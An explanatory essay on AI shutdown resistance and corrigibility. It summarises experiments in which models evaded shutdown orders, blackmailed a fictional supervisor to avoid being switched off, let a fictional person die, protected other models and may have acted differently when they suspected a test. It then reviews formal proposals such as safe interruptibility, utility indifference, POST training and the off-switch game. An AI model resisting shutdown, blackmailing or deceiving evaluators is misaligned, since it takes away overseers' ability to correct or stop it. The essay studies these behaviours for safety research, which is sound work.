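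A reader of the Google DeepMind report argued to one of the investigators that the models had followed the logic of the coffee robot but, for now, gave more weight to explicit instructions. The investigator replied that reasoning about the immediate task and following instructions were enough to explain the results. The investigator allowed that training might also have given the models a general habit of self-preservation, but no longer considered this test evidence of one. The reader saw little difference between that habit and reasoning about the task, because a model that reasons further will conclude that staying on helps with nearly every task. More trials with maths problems cannot settle whether models do extend their reasoning in this way.

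### Models that face replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 in a situation where no one had ordered it to shut down. The model had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In related tests, models sometimes used blackmail when the only pressure on them was the prospect of being replaced, and some let a fictional person die by failing to act. Explicit instructions against such behaviour did not reliably prevent it. Confusion about which instruction took priority is a weaker explanation here than in the maths test, because no reading of the instructions called for blackmail.

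The scenario was very contrived, however. It gave the model a threat, a deadline and damaging information about the key person involved, a setup common in thrillers. Language models learn from many stories, so the model may have continued this one in the usual way. Blackmail would still be harmful if the model were only imitating fiction. But it is hard to estimate from such a contrived scenario how often anything similar would happen in an ordinary office.

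In experiments by University of California researchers, models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario, according to Fortune (2026). The coffee argument does not obviously predict this, because protecting a second robot does not help the first one fetch coffee unless the two work together. The researchers suggested that models may be copying the way people protect those they care about, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". They also raised the possibility of "AI solidarity", which would need much more evidence than the simpler explanation, imitation.

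The published rates from Palisade's and Google DeepMind's tests are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since changed both the models and their training, so these rates are a poor guide to how an agent a company buys today would behave.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may act differently when it suspects that the situation is not real, which can mislead researchers. It might resist because it takes the shutdown message for part of a puzzle, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Or it might comply because it expects researchers to be watching, and then resist when it thinks they are not.

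Suppose two models each suspect a test in 60 percent of trials, and never in real use.

| | Resists when it suspects a test | Resists when it does not | Rate in the experiment | Rate in real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 34% | 4% | 22% | 4% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 22% | 40% |

The experiment gives the same result for models A and B, although model B resists shutdown ten times as often in real use. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know which trials each model identified as possible tests.

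Google DeepMind collected part of this information. In 33 percent of the trials where Gemini failed to comply, its notes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge and that Gemini was supposed to find a way around it. That share rose to 89 percent when Gemini had been instructed in advance to allow a shutdown. Failures with no sign of this suspicion fell from about 620 to about 18 per 1,000 trials.

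That points towards model A, but only weakly. Google DeepMind published no matching figure for the trials in which Gemini complied. If Gemini mentioned a puzzle in its notes just as often in those trials, the suspicion may have had nothing to do with the failures. Another copy of Gemini also classified the notes, with people checking a sample, and a model's notes may not include everything that affects what it does.

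Making a test more realistic helps, although a model that is good at spotting small inconsistencies will be hard to fool. Researchers could also vary the clues that a scenario is a test and measure how much the resistance rate changes. If it hardly changes, suspicion of being tested probably has little effect on the model's behavior, and they can put more trust in the result.

### Why the motive matters

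All these experiments measure what models do. Several motives could produce the same behaviour, but they lead to different predictions about when it will happen.

| Possible motive | Resists during a task? | Resists after the task? | Protects another model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing the task | Yes | No | Only if the task needs it |
| Staying in operation for its own sake | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
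| Solving an apparent puzzle | Yes | Only if the puzzle seems to continue | Only if that looks like part of the puzzle |
| Copying how people behave in stories | If the scene suggests it | If the scene suggests it | If the scene suggests it |

The maths tests best fit the motives in the first and third rows. The blackmail and the protection of other models fit the motive in the last row at least as well, and the behaviours may not all share one motive. The motive with the least support so far is staying in operation for its own sake. Three models always complied with shutdown once the task was finished, which is evidence against a strong drive of that kind in them. They could still have a weak one, or one that appears only when more is at stake than a few maths problems.

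A company's choice of safeguards depends on why its agent might resist being switched off. If the agent only wants to finish the task, a clear instruction that stopping takes priority should prevent most resistance, as it did for nearly every model in these tests. An agent that valued its own operation might follow that instruction only when it expected disobedience to fail, so the company would have to rely on keeping the switch out of its reach.

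Even the mildest motive on the list is a problem, because people usually need an emergency stop while a system is still working. The payments agent would probably shut down without resisting after it paid the last invoice, but by then the company would have lost the money it was trying to save.

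## Can a system be trained to be indifferent to being stopped?

An AI system can learn to avoid its off switch without planning to or knowing that the switch exists. If people keep stopping it in the middle of well-rewarded work during training, it may learn that such work isn't worth doing. Researchers have solved this problem for some simple learning systems. It is harder to make systems that plan indifferent to being stopped, and every method so far either leaves part of the problem unsolved or depends on something that nobody can yet check.

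### The robot that learned to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting a box. The robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owners would rather it brought in the boxes from outside. In a different setting, the same kind of learning might teach a robot to disable its off button.

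The trouble is that the robot treats the people who stop it as part of the job. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make an interruption look like the robot's own choice. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I, a rule that determines from events so far whether to interrupt, for example because someone has pressed the button.
- θ, the probability that the robot obeys when the rule calls for an interruption.
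- π_INT, a substitute policy that the robot follows while interrupted, such as "go back inside". (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

If π is the robot's own policy, the chance that it takes action a is:

θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

People want a stop to work every time, but a robot that people always stop at the same spot would never find out what lies beyond it. The scheme therefore starts with θ below 1, which lets the robot ignore some interruptions, and raises θ towards 1 as the robot learns.

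A policy is safely interruptible if there is some way of raising θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to 1 that still lets the policy's own choices eventually become as good as the best possible choices in a world without interruptions. This must hold for any rule I that determines when to interrupt and any policy π_INT that the system follows while interrupted. A robot with a safely interruptible policy keeps setting out to fetch boxes, even after people have carried it back inside a hundred times.

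### Why one learning method passes and another fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning from rewards. Each keeps a score Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, they adjust the score:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

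Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how far the score moves, and γ discounts later rewards. The methods differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the score of the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the score of the action a′ the robot takes next.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, which earns nothing in itself. Carrying a box in has a score of 1, and going back empty-handed has a score of 0. The current score for stepping outside is 0.9, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Then it starts to rain, and the interruption makes the robot go back in.

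- Q-learning looks at the best action, carrying a box: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.90.
- Sarsa looks at what the robot did, which was to go back: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45.

The Q-learning robot's score hasn't changed, so it will go out again. The Sarsa robot now prefers sorting boxes, which scores 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change to its update. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

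Q-learning passes only because the robot records that it went back inside. If it recorded that it had tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning would also lower its score for carrying boxes. Engineers therefore have to build the interruption into the robot's control software, since just picking the robot up would still bias what it learns.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the robot can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often. It also assumes that the designers chose the right rewards, so it does not address badly specified goals. And it describes only the robot's eventual behavior. One permitted schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in its current situation. After 100 visits, the robot still ignores 10 percent of interruptions, and after 10,000 visits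 it ignores 1 percent. No factory would accept an emergency stop that fails this often, so the robot would also need an ordinary power cut-off while it learned.

A safely interruptible robot acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare for being stopped. If people stop it at two o'clock every night, it may still start a delicate job at five to two. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

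The method also depends on the learning algorithm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test in which an agent crossing a small grid has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted on one square, and can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. Agents trained with Q-learning are indifferent to the interruption, but those trained with Sarsa or policy-gradient methods are not, although a simple change sometimes fixes this. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods when they train language models by trial and error. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made safe, so their theorem gives little assurance about the payments agent.

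When several systems learn side by side, each can also learn from the others' interruptions. Suppose people often stop a delivery robot in a corridor, and the robot behind it has to wait. The second robot may learn to avoid the corridor, although nobody has stopped it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adapts the definition to groups and shows that robots learning independently may need to detect one another's interruptions and discard the experience gained during them.

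### Compensating a system for being switched off

A system that plans ahead can work out that a shutdown would reduce its reward, even if nobody has ever stopped it. Rewarding it for shutting down can remove its incentive to resist, but too large a reward gives it an incentive to cause the shutdown. Russell's coffee robot, described earlier, gets 1 for a coffee, has a 10 percent chance of being switched off, and loses 0.02 if it disables the switch. If it also gets c for shutting down when someone presses the button, leaving the switch alone gives it 0.9 + 0.1c on average, and disabling the switch gives it 0.98. The robot resists if c is below 0.8. If c is above about 1.02, it does better by giving up 0.02 to get its own button pressed.

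The gap between those two values closes as tampering gets easier, and it also moves. If someone orders a second coffee, c must be at least 1.8 to prevent resistance, so setting c to 1 no longer works.

Utility indifference automatically adjusts the reward a system gets for being stopped. Armstrong (2010) proposed this method in *Utility indifference* for an AI system with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. If the system assigned equal utility to detonation and no detonation, it would have no reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving, so the person could still use it.

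Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the system's utility function for normal work, which gives every outcome a number, and let U_S be a utility function that rewards a proper shutdown. The system maximises:

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f, if somebody does

where f, calculated separately for each action the system might take beforehand, is:

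f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

Suppose a shutdown is worth 0 to the coffee robot. If the robot leaves the switch alone, f is 1, so its expected value is 1 whether or not someone presses the button. If it disables the switch, its expected value is 0.98 either way. It therefore leaves the switch alone, and it won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely. Once someone presses the button, the robot can no longer change f, so it gets the most value by shutting down properly.

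### Corrigibility and the switch nobody maintains

Soares and colleagues wanted more than this. They call a system corrigible if it meets at least four requirements. It must tolerate or help with attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates other systems. Soares and colleagues found that utility indifference completely fails the fourth requirement.

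Suppose the payments agent writes a small program to chase late refunds. A version that obeys shutdown orders takes slightly longer to write, so its value in normal work is 0.99. A version without that feature has a value of 1 in normal work, but it would keep running after a shutdown and do damage valued at −100.

| | Obeys shutdown | Ignores shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value in normal work | 0.99 | 1 |
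| Value after a shutdown, before compensation | 0 | −100 |
| Compensation f | 0.99 | 101 |
| Value after a shutdown, with compensation | 0.99 | 1 |

The agent writes the dangerous version because the compensation grows to cover whatever damage that version would do. It makes this choice however large the damage and however small the saving. For the same reason, it won't put effort into keeping its own off switch working.

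The formula also rewards what Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". Suppose a system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the compensation would raise the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. Building the arm raises the system's expected value from 5 to 10, so the system builds it. A system that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

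Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected values differently might fix the coin problem. They considered the failure involving successors harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it also makes the system indifferent. Armstrong had already warned that keeping a self-improving system indifferent would take great care.

Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutting down. A system running a building site could endanger people nearby if it stopped operating its equipment at once, but if it first dismantled everything it had begun, parts of the system could keep running for days. Engineers face the same question when they define a safe state for a machine, but they usually answer it for one machine at a time.

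### Thornley's proposal

*The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), explains more generally why the problem is hard. It proves three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. And the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Patience is useful in an agent that has to finish a long project, but it also makes the agent harder to stop.

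The results assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes, either placing one above the other or treating them as exactly equal. If two outcomes are exactly equal, any small improvement to one breaks the tie. Thornley therefore suggests giving up the complete ranking. Someone might be unable to choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still be unable to choose when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. People often have such preferences, but no set of numbers can represent them, because pistachio would have to equal both the value of plain mint and the higher value of mint with chips.

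Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, applies this to how long an agent runs before someone shuts it down. The agent should have:

- preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length
- no preference between any two runs of different lengths

Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

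Real agents rarely choose their run length outright. They can only make a long run more or less likely. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and several other conditions will choose option X over option Y whenever:

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

The sum covers every run length l that is possible under both options, and u(X | l) is how well X turns out if the run has length l. The sum doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths. The agent acts as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change when they would die.

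Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 percent chance of running for 60,000 steps and producing a summary that scores 3, and a 35 percent chance of running for 110,000 steps and producing one that scores 9. It could spend time on a script that raises the chance of the longer run to 75 percent, but the scores would fall to 1 for the shorter run and 7 for the longer one.

| | Expected score | Sum over run lengths |
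| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the odds alone | 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Write the script | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50 | 1 + 7 = 8 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent does not, because its work would be worse at either length.

This would hold even for an agent with bad goals, such as Thornley's example of an agent that only wants to make paperclips. It would still prefer more paperclips to fewer in a run of a given length, but it would not give up any paperclips to make its run longer.

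### Training an agent to choose at random

To instil POST, developers put an agent in the same situation many times and reduce its reward for repeating a run length it has already chosen often. In the version that Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested, the reward is:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c/m is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for that run length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is how many run lengths are available, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length. λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9.

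Suppose there are two run lengths and the agent has chosen the short one on all of its first four attempts. On the fifth, the exponent for another short run is 4 − 2 = 2, so the agent gets 0.81 times the usual reward. For a long run, the exponent is 0 − 2 = −2, so it gets 1.23 times the usual reward. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as possible within that length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an earlier paper by Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), found that simple agents in a small grid world learned to do this.

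Cullen and colleagues tested more capable learning agents on 200 grids unlike those in their training. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. Ordinary agents always settled on one run length. Agents trained with the new reward varied theirs, scoring about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that is 1 for an even split between two lengths. They also collected about 74 percent of the coins available for the chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for ordinary agents. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

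Language models are a more relevant test. In October 2026 the researchers found that the order in which they had listed the options had inflated their first results with these models. They repeated the work with four larger models and random ordering, and *Towards shutdownable agents* reports the new results. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 written scenarios in which it chose when it would be shut down and how well to do a task. On new tasks, the trained models varied their choice of shutdown time and still earned, on average, at least 99 percent of the score available for the time they had chosen.

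The researchers then gave the models problems like the one about the legal summary. Unlike in the training scenarios, the models can only change the odds in these problems. The table shows the share of answers in which a model gave something up to delay its shutdown. "Ordinary training" used the same scenarios but rewarded only the task score.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary training | POST training | Ordinary training, small gain | POST training, small gain |
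| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99% | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81% | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

POST training shifted every model in the intended direction, most clearly when delaying shutdown brought only a small gain. The training probably did not just make the models erratic. Random guessing would move the rates towards 50 percent, but two rates fell slightly below that, and the models still made sensible choices in control questions where changing the odds was plainly good or bad.

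Yet all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test, which a fully neutral model would never do. The models were also fairly small and were answering multiple-choice questions. Unlike the models in Palisade's experiment, they were not halfway through a real task with access to their own off switch.

### Does neutrality cost too much?

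Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button to stay on and collect one worth 400. An ordinary agent gets 400 every time. A neutral agent stops early half the time and averages 201. If there were ten possible run lengths and only one led to the large coin, the neutral agent would miss that coin nine times in ten. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

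Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness isn't the everyday one, since an agent can get a full score for doing well in a needlessly short run. Thornley replies that agents in the real world can seldom choose how long they run, so they would do their work without sacrificing anything to last longer. That is plausible for the payments agent, whose company can decide how long to run it. Neutrality is less attractive for a space probe that ought to protect itself from a failing battery, because a neutral agent treats an accidental breakdown much like a shutdown. No experiment has yet measured how much useful work neutral agents do without adjusting for run length.

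Thorstad also thinks that the theorems make the problem look harder than it is. His dog would like to eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. Thornley's first theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an agent to care, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. It is fine for an agent to avoid shutdown by pleasing its user, for example, but not by manipulating them. Run length is much easier to measure. It isn't yet known whether POST is easier to instil than an aversion to resisting shutdown, but Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

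### Can an agent without a full ranking be exploited?

An agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that each seem acceptable and end up worse off. It might swap mint ice cream with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to show that such agents need not choose plans that are worse than others available to them, in answer to an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that they do. Thornley's solution is for the agent to make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but he points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

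But sticking to a plan could create a new problem. When first switched on, an agent might choose at random between a plan in which people press the button and one in which they don't, and then defend its choice. If it chose the second plan, it would behave exactly like an agent that resists shutdown. Thornley's result about probabilities is meant to prevent this, since defending the plan would require the agent to give something up and would only change the odds of a longer run. The protection therefore depends on the agent meeting his other conditions as well as POST.

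The old problem of successors also applies here. When a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents* asked about agents that start other agents, the reply was that POST by itself guarantees nothing about them. An exact copy of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. This is some reassurance about copies, but less about the payments agent, which might hand part of its work to an agent that runs on another company's model and has had no such training.

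### Proofs about corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an agent's aims instead of balancing them. The agent has five scores, from highest priority to lowest: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. The scores are weighted so far apart that no gain on a lower-ranked one can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. For example, if a task can add at most 1 point and defying an order subtracts 10, no task can outweigh defying an order.

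This addresses the gap that Soares and colleagues found, because an agent with a separate score for keeping its switch accessible has a reason to look after the switch. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and copy themselves. If the agent has learned the scores with only a small error, the chance of a violation is also small.

Learning scores that accurate is difficult. Developers would need a measure of deference or truthfulness that is reliable even in situations nobody anticipated, and an agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find the cases where a measure is wrong. The proof assumes good measures and doesn't show how to build them.

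Nayebi also proves that no test can tell, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever resist being switched off. Suppose an attacker has altered an agent so that it runs some other program and ignores its off switch only if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the agent will disobey then means predicting whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program. Nayebi's proof doesn't rule out checking particular agents, or checking any agent over a fixed number of steps. A company could use the fixed-length check to let an agent run for a limited period before checking it again.

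### What developers do now

The large AI companies have taken a simpler approach. They write down that their models should accept shutdown, then train the models on those documents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not undermine appropriate human oversight, and should generally put this ahead of its other values when they conflict. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction or shutdown. The constitution's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

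OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. A 2025 version told models not to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation and evading shutdown. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and keeps models subject to human oversight.

Neither document aims to make a model indifferent to being stopped. A model that had fully absorbed Anthropic's constitution would care about leaving the off switch alone, so it might also have a reason to repair the switch or make sure its sub-agents could be stopped. Utility indifference and POST give a model no such reason. Thornley regards training a model to care in this way as an earlier line of defence, with POST as a backup. He gives four reasons the training could fail: developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the model may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards,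 nobody can yet check which lesson it learned, and it may start working against its training partway through.

Evidence is mixed on how well such training carries over to new situations. In the tests described earlier, most models accepted shutdown when told to, which suggests that a general habit of following instructions extends to shutdown orders. But instructions often failed with Grok 4 and did not reliably prevent blackmail. Those models predate the 2026 documents. The POST experiments measure how well training carries over most directly, although for a different trait and in smaller models. In those experiments, a modest change in the form of the question removed much of the training's effect.

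As a remedy, Thorstad and Thornley both support including many more shutdown requests in training. The agent that pays invoices, for example, could receive them halfway through a batch, with and without a reason, and while sub-agents were still running. Developers could reserve some kinds of request only for testing, to see whether the agent had learned to stop or had just memorized the examples.

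## Would a system unsure of what people want accept the off switch?

Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it is certain that its only goal is to fetch coffee. Russell proposes making the machine unsure whether it has the right goal. It would then have a reason to let people stop it, because a person who reaches for the switch probably has information the machine lacks. By contrast, utility indifference and Thornley's proposal try to remove a system's reason to resist being stopped.

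Russell bases this on three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that its owner wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. Researchers call this an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The person and the machine share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is.

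### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to shutdown. Russell was one of them. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth u to a person. The robot doesn't know u, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. It has three options:

- act without asking, which is worth u
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
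- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either permit it or switch the robot off

The person knows u and permits the action only if u is positive. Waiting is therefore worth u when u is positive and 0 when it isn't, which mathematicians write as max(u, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to go by the average, E[u], and either act or switch itself off. The gain from waiting is:

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

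The gain is never negative. For any u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[u] and 0. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, the gain is above zero.

Suppose the payments agent could pay a batch of invoices early to earn discounts. It estimates an 80 percent chance that this would benefit the company by 10,000 euros. There is a 20 percent chance that the company needs the cash for wages, and then paying early would do 20,000 euros of damage. The finance director knows which is true. In thousands of euros, the options are worth:

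- paying at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 4 because the director stops the agent only when paying would do harm. A random power cut with a one-in-five chance of happening would stop the agent just as often, but waiting to see whether it happened would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than paying at once. The coffee robot in effect treats a person at the switch as an obstacle, like a power cut, while the payments agent accepts the stop because it carries information about u.

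### Mistakes and overconfidence

Now suppose the director judges wrongly with probability e, whether the batch is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the director makes mistakes more often than that, the agent does better by paying without asking.

The agent tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident:

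| Agent's confidence that paying early is good | Paying at once | Waiting, if the director is never wrong | Gain from waiting | Agent waits if the director's error rate is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never better to wait |

An agent that is certain of what people want gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, even if that person is never wrong, and it loses by waiting if the person can make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result for a robot with no uncertainty and a person who makes mistakes.

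People would sometimes want a system not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the chance that the person permits the action at 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, the director wrongly blocks 27 percent of good batches but wrongly allows only 12 percent of bad ones. Waiting is worth about 5.4, so the agent still asks. If β is 20, waiting is worth about 3.9, so the agent pays without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends this work to other patterns of human error.

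Real supervisors may do worse. If the director matched the rates Anthropic reported for people supervising its coding agent, approving 97 percent of good batches and blocking only 13.6 percent of bad ones, waiting would be worth 4.3, barely more than paying at once. If the agent were 90 percent confident, waiting and paying at once would each be worth about 7. An inattentive supervisor misses errors and also gives the agent less reason to defer.

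Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. A machine with no idea what the company wanted could not choose a sensible payment to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### What happens when the robot has learned enough?

A robot in an assistance game is supposed to learn what people want, but its reason to defer to them shrinks as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this could make a machine resist shutdown even while it is still unsure. Suppose the machine considers three goals equally likely, starts work on one, and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It infers that it chose the wrong goal. Letting them switch it off may be better than guessing between the other two, since the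 programmers will then pursue the right one. But an even better option might be to avoid the shutdown, find out which goal is right, and pursue that goal itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap. In their game, the robot can learn about u only from the person's decision at the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

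In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) show how easily this can happen when the game has more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot now knows that the action is bad, but it ignores the order because it can use the other 99 rounds to propose something better. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". If the person orders a shutdown when they could have said "wait", the robot can infer that none of its other actions is worth staying on for. This again assumes that the person doesn't make mistakes.

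In 2022, Russell debated the problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell argued that the machine would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original paper. Yudkowsky replied that if people give a machine a flawed method for learning their values, it will learn the wrong goal and then pursue it.

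Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a machine that has learned exactly what people want needs an off switch, because a person may know some fact about the world that the machine doesn't. For example, the company's director might have heard that a supplier is about to go bankrupt.

The machine may also never learn the right goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that watching people can leave a machine uncertain about what they want, even if they always act sensibly. Suppose a clerk pays an invoice on the day it is due. The clerk may want to keep cash in the bank for as long as possible, or only to avoid late fees, in which case any of the ten days ending on the due date would do. If the machine initially assigned the two goals equal probability, it should now assign the first a probability of 91 percent. If both goals required the same payments, the machine could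 never tell them apart by watching. Russell also considers watching insufficient, and wants people to teach the machine and the machine to ask questions.

### A bug that listening cannot fix

Uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one wrong sign invalidates the result. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 to a person, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

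In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person can reveal about θ will change its choice. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0. The robot is still uncertain and still trying to serve the person, but it doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5 percent of games, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the other games can earn.

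A few months earlier, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in Russell's group had studied robots with wrong models of what people want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), they simulated robots that learned people's preferences from their orders. When a robot's model left out something that people cared about, the robot obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did well. The researchers therefore recommended erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

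They also proposed a trial period. The robot obeys every order at first (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. This helped robots whose models left something out, but Carey points out that it would not help a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. If the robot mistakes the order to shut down for an order to do something else, its model will seem to explain every order perfectly, and once the trial is over it may never shut down when told to.

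Gleave replied that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that, as far as he knew, the inventors of the off-switch game never claimed it would work under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to the inventors, but people most need an off switch when someone has made an implementation mistake.

### Will the robot value the answer?

The argument for waiting resembles an older theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the theorem holds only for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might want a cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such an agent may avoid information because it could be misleading. And no real machine can be sure of updating correctly,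 because the exact calculation is too hard for large problems.

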